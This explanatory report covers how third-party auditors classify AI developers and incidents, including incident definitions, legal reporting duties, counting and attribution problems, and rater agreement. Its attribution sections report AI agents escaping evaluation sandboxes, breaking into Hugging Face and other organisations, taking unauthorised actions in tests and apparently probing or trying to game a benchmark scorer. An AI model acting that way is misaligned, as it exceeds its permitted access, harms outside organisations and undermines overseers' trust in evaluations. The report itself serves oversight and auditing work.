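# Consistency and neutrality of third-party auditors who classify AI developers and incidents

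## Who classifies AI developers and incidents, and what the classifications are used for

Third-party auditors of artificial intelligence are organisations that sort AI developers, their models and their products' failures into defined categories, and are independent of the companies that build the systems. They include non-profits, university groups, start-ups, consultancies and government institutes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* includes an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Courts, buyers and newspapers now use the auditors' labels, so it matters whether auditors apply them consistently and without favouring anyone.

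Auditors classify incidents, developers and models. Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, is a case in which a social network's software translated "good morning" as "attack them" and the user who had posted it was arrested. *When AI Systems Fail* (2020), the Partnership on AI post that launched the database, used the case as an example. The best-known labels for developers are the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which ranked Anthropic first of nine companies and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

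Models are judged against thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set by a developer or a law, at which stronger duties or safeguards apply. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that can substantially help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. A model that crosses such a threshold needs extra safeguards, and the developer must then test whether they work. Governments have also begun to make such judgements. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI limited the preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" in the summer of 2026 because the US government wanted time for capability assessments. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

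### Kinds of auditor

Writers on auditing classify audits by the auditor's relation to the company under examination. They agree that a first-party audit is a company's examination of its own products, but disagree about how to define the other categories. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a convention in which a second-party audit comes from a customer or someone the customer hires, as when a public agency checks a facial recognition system for bias before buying it. A third-party audit comes from an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose, usually working to standards set beforehand. Investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits do not conventionally count as audits.

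Other definitions depend on whether the auditor has a contract with the organisation being audited. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes all of a developer's contractors as second parties, including the large accounting firms, and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual tie to the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also excludes anyone the audited organisation hires, but counts regulators, journalists and non-profits as third parties.

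The disagreement affects which bodies count as third-party auditors. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, signed an assessment agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. That makes it a second-party auditor under the strict, contract-based test but a third-party auditor under the older convention. A university group that labels incidents from press reports needs no contract, so it passes the strict test, but by convention its work is not an audit. The broad sense of "third-party auditor" covers both, since it includes any body outside the developer that assigns developers, models or incidents to categories, with or without inside access. A buyer or a court can rely on labels from either kind of body.

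Auditors in this broad sense differ most in what information they can access. Public-source monitors, such as the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, work mainly from published material. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that another such monitor, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, has classified 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause, harm and severity. The tracker uses large language models because the volume of reports has made human review impractical, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's index is also in this group, although it supplements public documents with a survey of the companies.

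When a monitor relies on public sources, anyone can check its evidence and dispute its labels. But the evidence is limited to what companies and reporters chose to publish. Published test results rarely show the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

Inside evaluators get non-public access from the developer. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions; SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities; and Transluce, a non-profit research group. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do similar work for governments. An evaluator is "embedded" if its staff work inside the company. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026.

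Most outside evaluations have given evaluators no access to a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and the developer decides who gets access. The literature reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) suggests that evaluation capacity is concentrated in well-resourced places and that evaluators from the Global South are consistently underrepresented.

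Outside evaluators also do different kinds of work. Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between checking the developer's own tests, testing the model with the evaluator's own methods, and providing expertise or staff the developer lacks. A reader who learns only that outsiders "evaluated" a model cannot tell which of these they did. Confirming that a developer followed its own procedure also does not show that the procedure was good.

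### Who uses the labels, and what a wrong one costs

Regulators use incident classifications as evidence. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta described a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count depends on what counts as one incident and what counts as losing control. A company has to answer for trivial faults if the category is too wide, while a pattern of serious ones stays hidden if it is too narrow.

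Lawmakers want trends more than single cases. Simon Mylius, who helped develop the MIT tracker, told Time that trends were very hard to see in the incident database because it lacked structure. Labelling the incidents helps only if raters apply the labels consistently over time. Otherwise, a rise in incidents labelled "malicious use" may reflect a change of rater, and a legislature may respond to a problem that has not grown.

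Buyers use the labels as information about vendors. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the index that way, but cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use. An overly generous grade can leave the buyer with a product that fails, while an overly harsh one can lose the developer a sale and may push the buyer towards something worse. Shared assessments save each buyer the expense of its own investigation, an advantage that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for an auditing profession. But a mistake in a shared assessment affects every buyer who relies on it.

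Some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether because they cannot estimate it. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the standardised risk data that underwriters need, and they expect businesses that build on audited models to get better terms. If auditors' labels were too lenient, insurers would charge too little for the risks they took on, and would probably discover this only after a large claim.

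Journalists base news stories on these classifications. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, in the July index, Anthropic came first with only a C+, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A change in rank is news whether the company or the grading changed, and the rank alone does not show which.

Developers also use these classifications. They cite outside evaluators in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's properties and risks. They can learn from other companies' accidents too. For example, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search the incident database, find incident 72 and decide to clearly label translated text as machine output.

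Developers also suffer the most visible harm when a classification is mistakenly harsh. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, the US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models over their cyber capabilities. If such a judgement is mistaken, the company loses weeks of business. If a judgement mistakenly clears a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people who never saw the label. Other developers may suffer too. Brundage and colleagues cite the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which set back the whole industry, including safer operators. They also warn that when buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careful ones pay for precautions that earn them nothing.

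### Five properties of a classification

Whether a label deserves reliance depends on five properties that are easily confused. A classification is consistent when similar cases receive the same label regardless of who rates them, when, or which company is involved. It is valid when it describes what it is supposed to describe. Labels are comparable when they mean the same thing for different developers or incidents, so that readers can rank or count those developers or incidents together. An auditor is independent when its money, staff, appointment and future work do not depend on those it classifies. It is neutral when its method and judgement do not favour any of them.

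Consider an invented auditor, Alder, which is funded by an endowment and takes no money from AI companies. Its codebook, the written rules for categorizing cases, defines a "severe" incident only as one that caused "significant" harm. One rater marks an incident severe because a coding assistant deleted a small firm's customer records. Another rater marks the same loss at a similar firm, caused by a different company's assistant, as moderate. Alder is fully independent and nobody pressured either rater, but its count of severe incidents is nearly useless because the definition is too vague for raters to apply consistently.

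Birch, also invented, has a stricter codebook. It gives a developer one point for every safety document published in English and bases the grade on the total. Ten raters working separately reach the same total, and two developers with the same number of documents always get the same grade. But a company that does identical work and publishes it in Chinese scores nothing, while a company whose communications department publishes many safety documents in English scores very well. Birch is consistent but biased. Its grades are also invalid as measures of safety, since the number of documents a company publishes is a poor guide to what it does. An inspection of Birch's accounts would not reveal these problems, because they come from the scoring rule.

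A collection of incidents can be skewed even if no rater makes a mistake. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) acknowledged that the AI Incident Database drew largely on the English-speaking world. He also wrote that staff at the Partnership on AI's member organisations had supplied much of the early data, and that this was a major reason Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the most-reported companies.

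Sound results can still be hard to compare if evaluators had different amounts of time. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed having four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A clean result after four days is weaker evidence than one after 20, even if the testers were equally competent and honest.

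### From incident lists to embedded evaluators

In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested giving outside auditors privileged, secure access to developers' private information so that they could check claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Such audits were not yet in practice, and the paper acknowledged that nobody had established techniques for them.

Monitoring AI incidents through public sources required no permission. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit consortium of businesses and other institutions, opened the AI Incident Database in November 2020. Early on, it held 1,174 articles about 77 incidents, according to *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. Its founders drew on aviation records, which cover near misses as well as crashes, and on computer security's public list of software vulnerabilities, which gives each vulnerability its own identifier. Aviation authorities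 call a cockpit fire an "incident" if the crew puts it out at once and an "accident" if it burns somebody.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology provided the first complete set of categories in July 2021. Introducing it, McGregor said that reasonable parties could have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. The database was built to hold several taxonomies side by side, deliberately without naming one correct label. This suits researchers better than regulators, who have to settle on one.

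Ratings of whole companies followed, starting with the first Future of Life Institute index in late 2024. A handful of developers also began giving evaluators early access to models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this practice as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. Their definition requires rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems within about a year of the state of the art.

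Existing work fell short of almost every part of that definition:

- Most evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning that they could send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. Testing windows rarely exceeded a few weeks and often shrank to days.
- Evaluators worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. They used different threat models and scoring rules, and often left unwritten what it took to pass, so that comparisons between assessments were difficult or meaningless.
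- Assessments were snapshots of products that companies went on changing.
- Evaluators tested models and paid little attention to how the company itself managed risk. Developers' claims about their safeguards were often too vague for anyone to verify.
- Participation was voluntary and concentrated in a few companies. The survey's contributors knew of no third-party test of a Chinese system before its release.

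In one partial exception, METR had reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose.

The survey warrants some caution because several of its contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits it recommends, and it relies on their own experience where published sources are lacking. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had already conceded much of the survey's diagnosis. It wrote in August 2025 that few organisations could do rigorous assessments and that the lack of technical standards made results hard to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise found little consensus on protocols, scope or disclosure.

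The main change in 2026 was that developers became more willing to promise evaluators access. In July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. After a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers did not expect, Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

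Within a week, evaluators responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on what they find. At the end of the month, six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a White House commitment that included independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. Lawmakers in California and elsewhere wanted to make audits mandatory, but News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that they were still learning what evaluators do.

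On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Depending on the assessment, the four can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than most evaluators could see a year earlier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms still fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

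## Defining an incident and deciding which actor it belongs to

Anyone who counts AI incidents needs rules for deciding whether an incident happened, how many happened, and which person or organisation each one belongs to. Auditors write these rules into their codebooks. Reasonable auditors can choose different rules and get different totals from the same events. A company's record can therefore look better or worse under different rules, even if its systems behave the same.

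### What counts as an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database's published codebook, defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated and which harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Before creating a record, an editor looks for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To test the causal link, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the main cause.

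These rules exclude many events that people might call AI failures. If a chatbot invents a court case, the editors would record an incident if a lawyer files the document with the court, but normally not if the lawyer notices the error while drafting. An outage that affects thousands of users counts only if it has serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme does not count if ordinary access controls failed and no AI component caused the leak.

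An event counts as a near miss when something independent of the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. This rule keeps working safeguards from counting against the companies that built them. But it also means the database doesn't record how often those safeguards were needed, which a regulator might well want to know.

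Because the definition includes the word "alleged", the database's editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether each claim is true. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the decision usually depends on whether someone alleges that an event meets the stricter criteria. Editors can therefore record an event long before a court or regulator has finished considering it, but only if they can find someone making the allegation. The database is known to overrepresent English-language sources and prominent companies, and Atherton and McGregor expect it to underrepresent harms inside private organisations. The database's total is best read as a count of public allegations that passed the editors' checks.

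By 2022 the editors had a backlog of reports that described real risks but no harmful event. McGregor and colleagues proposed a second tier for them, the "issue", defined as an alleged harm by an AI system that has yet to occur or be detected. Their hardest example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but the editors held them back because they knew of no Palestinian whom the software had misidentified. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy and to freedom from discrimination. But Palestinians might argue that the guards would impose the same harms without the software, in which case the reports would fail the causal test. With a single tier, the editors had to either call the system an incident or leave it out, but the second tier would let them keep it in the database as an issue while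 that argument continued.

McGregor and colleagues borrowed the two tiers from aviation and computer security, the fields that had inspired the database. They also thought the lower tier would be useful if governments started to penalise companies for hiding incidents, because a company could disclose an event first and argue about its classification later.

Deciding which tier an event belongs to still requires judgement. A study showing that marks on a stop sign can fool image-recognition software counts as an issue. If somebody alters a real sign and a car drives through the junction, that is an incident. A failed attempt may count as a near miss, provided it put a real target in danger and something outside the system prevented the harm.

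### What the law requires developers to report

Legal definitions have more direct consequences, because a developer has to report any event that meets them. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* gives the Act's full definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm. *Article 73* requires reports from providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring and policing. Article 55 imposes a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only the Article 73 duty.

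California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the term "critical safety incident" and applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). The legislature had first passed a broader one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley said it brought the law closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

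| Law and term | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | For systemic-risk models, "without undue delay" |
| California SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit it, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
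| New York RAISE Act, final version: "critical safety incident" | The same four events | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, original version: "safety incident" | Critical harm; or a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, escape or theft of weights, critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use, if the event demonstrates an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |

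The EU's Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines for companies that sign it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

The EU's definition covers much smaller events than the American ones. California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The AI Incident Database counts the arrest over a mistranslated "good morning" post as an incident. A similar case might qualify in the EU as a breach of fundamental rights, if the system were covered by one of the two reporting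 duties, but the harm would be far below the California and New York thresholds.

Only the last of the four events in the American definition can occur without injury or damage, and it does not apply to deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception is sensible because treating every such result as a reportable incident would discourage useful tests. But the developer usually designs the test, so it has a large say in what the test was designed to elicit. New York's original definition had no such exception. It could have covered a model that acted on its own during a test, as long as the event demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm.

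Filing an incident report does not settle who was at fault. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets large developers argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

Outsiders will struggle to check how developers apply these definitions. Each state asks the developer to explain why an event qualifies, but exempts the report from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Monitors who rely on public sources will see these summaries but not the individual cases. Adding the two states' figures together could also count some events twice, since a developer may have reported the same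 event to both.

### How many incidents there were

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests illustrate the counting problem. The institute found that a model took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions in total, and a single model took 17 of them.

A newspaper could accurately use any of several figures in its headline. There was one report of unsanctioned behaviour. About 8% of runs (10 of 122) included at least one unsanctioned action. There were 19 unsanctioned actions, or roughly one for every six runs, and one model was responsible for 89% of them. The number of incidents might even be zero under the AI Incident Database's rules, because editors normally exclude failures that stay inside a test and do no outside harm, in which case the report would be classed as an "issue".

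The figure of 17 out of 19 looks damning for the model concerned, but it does not show that this model was more likely to misbehave. For that, a reader also needs the number of runs each model had. If each run involved one model, the two remaining actions took up one or two runs, so the model with 17 actions misbehaved in eight or nine. Suppose, for illustration, that the institute had tested only two models, and that the first misbehaved in eight runs and the second in two:

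| Invented division of the 122 runs | First model: runs with an unsanctioned action | Second model: runs with an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| 61 runs each | 8 of 61 (13%) | 2 of 61 (3%) |
| 100 runs and 22 runs | 8 of 100 (8%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |

With an equal division, the first model misbehaves four times as often. With the unequal one, the second model comes out slightly worse. If the reader counts actions instead, the first model is worse in both cases, since even over 100 runs its 17 actions come to 0.17 per run, against 0.09 for the second model. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether it can leave a model unattended may care most about how many runs go wrong, while someone estimating the damage may care more about how much the model does in a run that goes wrong. With either measure, two bad runs out of 22 are too few to support a ranking.

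Incident databases have the same problem on a larger scale, and they usually don't record the number of runs. Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, such as the number of people who used a system or the miles a car drove. A widely used chatbot will appear in more incidents than an obscure one even if it fails less often.

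Editors of incident databases also have to divide up events that have no clear boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some of the families' children went into foster care. An editor could record one scandal or a separate incident for every family. The starting date is also unclear, because nobody knows precisely when the faulty component entered the process. Similarly, investigators sometimes group a dozen or more crashes involving one car company's software, and the published accounts lack the detail needed to separate them.

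The database partly solves this problem with the "variant", which Atherton and McGregor define as a distinct incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced the idea because text and image generators could produce thousands of similar failures, far more than human editors could record one by one. If checkpoint software misidentified 20 people in the same way, the database could hold one incident and 19 variants. An analyst would then count 20 cases with variants included, or one without them.

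The guide also lets editors create one record for a disinformation campaign and another for a single video within it, if both are useful to people searching the database. This makes sense for an archive, but anyone who adds up the records will count the video twice.

A change in the classification rules can also look like a change in how often incidents occur. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database recorded harms spread across a whole society, such as YouTube's reported tendency to recommend election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. The 2026 guide appears narrower, since under it a purely statistical pattern counts as an issue until someone can identify the events behind it. If editors apply the new rule only to new reports, such incidents may seem to decline after 2026. Routine corrections also affect the figures, because a company's total immediately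 rises when editors discover that two names refer to it and merge the entries.

The 80 "loss of control" incidents that California's attorney general cited against OpenAI could likewise be reports, test runs, individual actions or affected organisations.

### Whose incident it was

In 2026, several AI systems escaped their tests and broke into the computers of real organisations. These intrusions made it harder for auditors to decide which actor an incident belongs to, because the model, the company that built it and the people who set up the test could all plausibly be called responsible.

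From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI, 2026). METR documented the case alongside the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

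Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The evaluations were misconfigured, and according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. An outside contractor, Irregular, also tested models from Meta and Google, so one company may have built the model while another ran the test.

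The AI Incident Database gives each role its own field. The "developer" built or supplied the AI technology, and the "deployer" selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in the event. A model goes in a field for "implicated systems" and never in a field for responsible actors. That seems right for most purposes, since a model cannot pay compensation or repair a faulty test environment. The model's name is still worth recording because other people may be running the same model.

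In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so the record is fairly simple. If a contractor ran a test, the developer field would name the company that built the model and the deployer field would name the contractor. But the deployer field could also include the company that ordered the test and whoever left an internet connection open, even though their roles were quite different. If a model escaped through that open connection, an editor would need to explain in the description who left it open, since the fields would not show this.

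The choice of field also affects how companies compare. If an auditor counts incidents by developer, a contractor's mistake adds to the record of a company that only supplied the model. If the auditor counts by deployer, testing incidents count against a developer that runs its own tests but not against one that hires a contractor, so a developer could improve its record by outsourcing its riskiest tests. Publishing both counts would make this shift visible.

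Some evidence suggests that an agent's setup strongly affects its behavior. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's production setup. If that is correct, an auditor who blames only the model leaves out much of the explanation, and should also record the safeguards and instructions around it. However, the figure comes from OpenAI, which has the most to gain from it. The finding also does not clear OpenAI, which was responsible for both the test setup and the product.

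#### "Attack", "accident" or "misalignment"

The words used for these events also imply judgements about the actor. "Attack" is a fair description from Hugging Face's side, since intruders entered its systems without permission, but readers may think a person planned the intrusion. The database's guide uses "misuse" for the intentional use of AI to cause harm, and nothing in METR's or OpenAI's findings described here suggests that anybody at OpenAI wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face.

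"Accident" better fits the companies' lack of intent. But Paeth and colleagues point out that the term nominally excludes purposeful harm. Hundreds of agents working together to enter another organisation's systems acted in a more directed way than a car that misreads a road sign. The word may also make an event sound unavoidable when better precautions could have prevented it.

Calling an incident "misalignment" is a claim about its cause. The term usually means that a system pursued something its developer did not want, so an auditor needs evidence about why the system acted as it did. Accounts of the Hugging Face case differ on the agents' motive. Tom's Guide says the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. An agent that studies the scorer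 may still hope to exploit it, so the two accounts do not fully conflict. But "cheating" implies a settled plan to obtain a false score, which goes further than METR's conclusion.

A badly configured test can make an incident harder to attribute. Suppose a model is told to break into a practice computer inside a sealed network, but the testers have left the network open and the model reaches a real company's computer instead. It may have done what they asked without being able to tell the difference. The company has still suffered an intrusion, but "misalignment" would be the wrong diagnosis. That diagnosis would be much stronger if the model had recognised that the computer was real and carried on anyway. Auditors can distinguish these cases only if they have records of what the model saw and did, which usually requires the developer to give them access.

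The label can also affect legal duties. Under California's law, "loss of control" is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in by AI agents that hurt nobody would not meet that part of the definition. It might qualify under the part about deception, but only if the agents had deceived their own developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The attorney general may therefore be using "loss of control" differently from the statute.

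An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by describing the action before explaining it. The sentence "OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission during an evaluation" is informative and doesn't depend on any theory of motive. Atherton and McGregor likewise tell editors to leave speculative motives out of descriptions.

### The same choices in conflict data

Researchers who count political violence have faced these problems for longer. Two of their best-known sources are the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, and Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an independent monitor. Both turn news and other reports into lists of events with dates, places and actors, but their totals for the same country can be very different.

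UCDP's georeferenced dataset includes an event only if an organised actor used armed force against another organised actor or against civilians, and the violence directly caused at least one death. UCDP also includes a pair of warring parties only if their fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. ACLED has no minimum number of deaths. It includes protests, riots and some non-violent developments, such as troop movements, and it records unidentified actors under labels such as "unidentified armed group".

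If an army and a named rebel group fought over a village for three days and four people died, all on the third day, ACLED would record three events because it separates events by day. UCDP would record one, for the third day, and only if the two sides had passed the 25-death threshold. If thousands of people then marched peacefully against the fighting, ACLED would add a fourth event, but UCDP would not record the march. The break-in at Hugging Face could count as three events under ACLED's daily rule.

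Kristine Eck (2012) compared the two sources in *In data we trust?* She warned researchers who study violence within countries to be wary of ACLED because of its uneven quality control, but noted that only ACLED could help those interested in non-violent events. By contrast, Raleigh, Kishi and Linke (2023) argued in *Political instability patterns are obscured by conflict dataset scope conditions, sources, and coding choices* that restrictive rules about what to include can hide much of the instability in a country.

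Both comparisons came from people with a stake in one of the datasets. Eck worked in the Uppsala department that produces UCDP's data, and Raleigh founded ACLED. That does not make either of them wrong, and other researchers can check their arguments against the datasets' public codebooks. The disagreement is partly about the quality of the work, where one dataset may be better, and partly about purpose. A scholar of civil war may need UCDP's threshold to exclude minor clashes, while an aid agency choosing a safe road may need to know about every armed group, named or not.

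AI incident monitors are closer to ACLED in how they treat unknown actors. When a source does not name the person behind a scam, the AI Incident Database's editors can enter "scammers" as the deployer. This keeps the event in the data, but it means the total for any named actor will be too low by an unknown amount.

### Recording facts that people dispute

Editors often have to publish before the facts are settled, and some facts never will be. Paeth and colleagues note that device logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and that even developers may not know how a customer configured their system. The causal test is also uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

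One remedy is to mark how certain each fact is instead of marking the whole incident. Paeth and colleagues describe the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies the technical causes of incidents. Annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential" and save the passage they relied on and their reason for the choice. Later editors can change the label on a single entry, and researchers can decide whether to include the uncertain ones.

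Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event but denies wider wrongdoing, the editor states the event directly and stays cautious about the rest. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editor can state the finding and name the body that made it. If a company settles without admitting the claims, they remain alleged.

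For the break-in at Hugging Face, an editor could apply three labels as follows:

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 | Confirmed | Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI later investigated it |
| About 700 agents took part | Confirmed by METR | METR investigated the agents' behaviour, so the record should name it as the source |
| The agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark | Disputed | Tom's Guide and METR describe the motive differently |
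| OpenAI broke the law | Alleged, if a plaintiff claims it | Only a court can confirm it |

"Confirmed" is the label most open to abuse, since a company can confirm its own version of events, so an editor should say who confirmed what. A developer's admission that its model caused damage is strong evidence because it goes against the developer's interest, but the developer's statement that the damage was minor is much weaker evidence.

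The database's guide forbids editors to guess a developer's name from a system's style or market share. So an editor writing on 17 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in but before OpenAI had traced it, would have had to leave the developer field without a company name. Anyone counting incidents by developer that week would have missed the case, and OpenAI's count would have risen later for an event already in the database.

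New evidence sometimes undermines a record entirely, as when a video that experts had called a deepfake turns out to be genuine. In such cases, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the entry, move it to another category or remove it from the incident collection. They also ask editors to leave a note when they change an incident's boundaries, so that researchers can later see why the total changed.

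## Consistency: whether different raters put the same case in the same category

After an editor establishes what happened and who was involved, someone still has to decide how severe the incident was, what caused it and what kind of risk it involved. To measure how much these decisions depend on the rater, auditors have two or more raters label the same cases separately and compare the labels. The published comparisons for AI incidents are mostly small. They suggest that raters can agree well on narrow questions but often disagree about severity, which many readers care about most.

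### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases to which two raters give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If nearly all incidents are minor, two raters who mark everything "not severe" without reading the reports will agree every time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of factors that influence responses to cyberattacks, gives the standard formula:

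κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two raters each label the same 100 incidents:

| | Second rater: severe | Second rater: not severe | Total |
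|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: severe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First rater: not severe | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each rater calls 20% of incidents severe. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, both would say "severe" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "not severe" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The table also shows that the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 incidents that at least one of them called severe.

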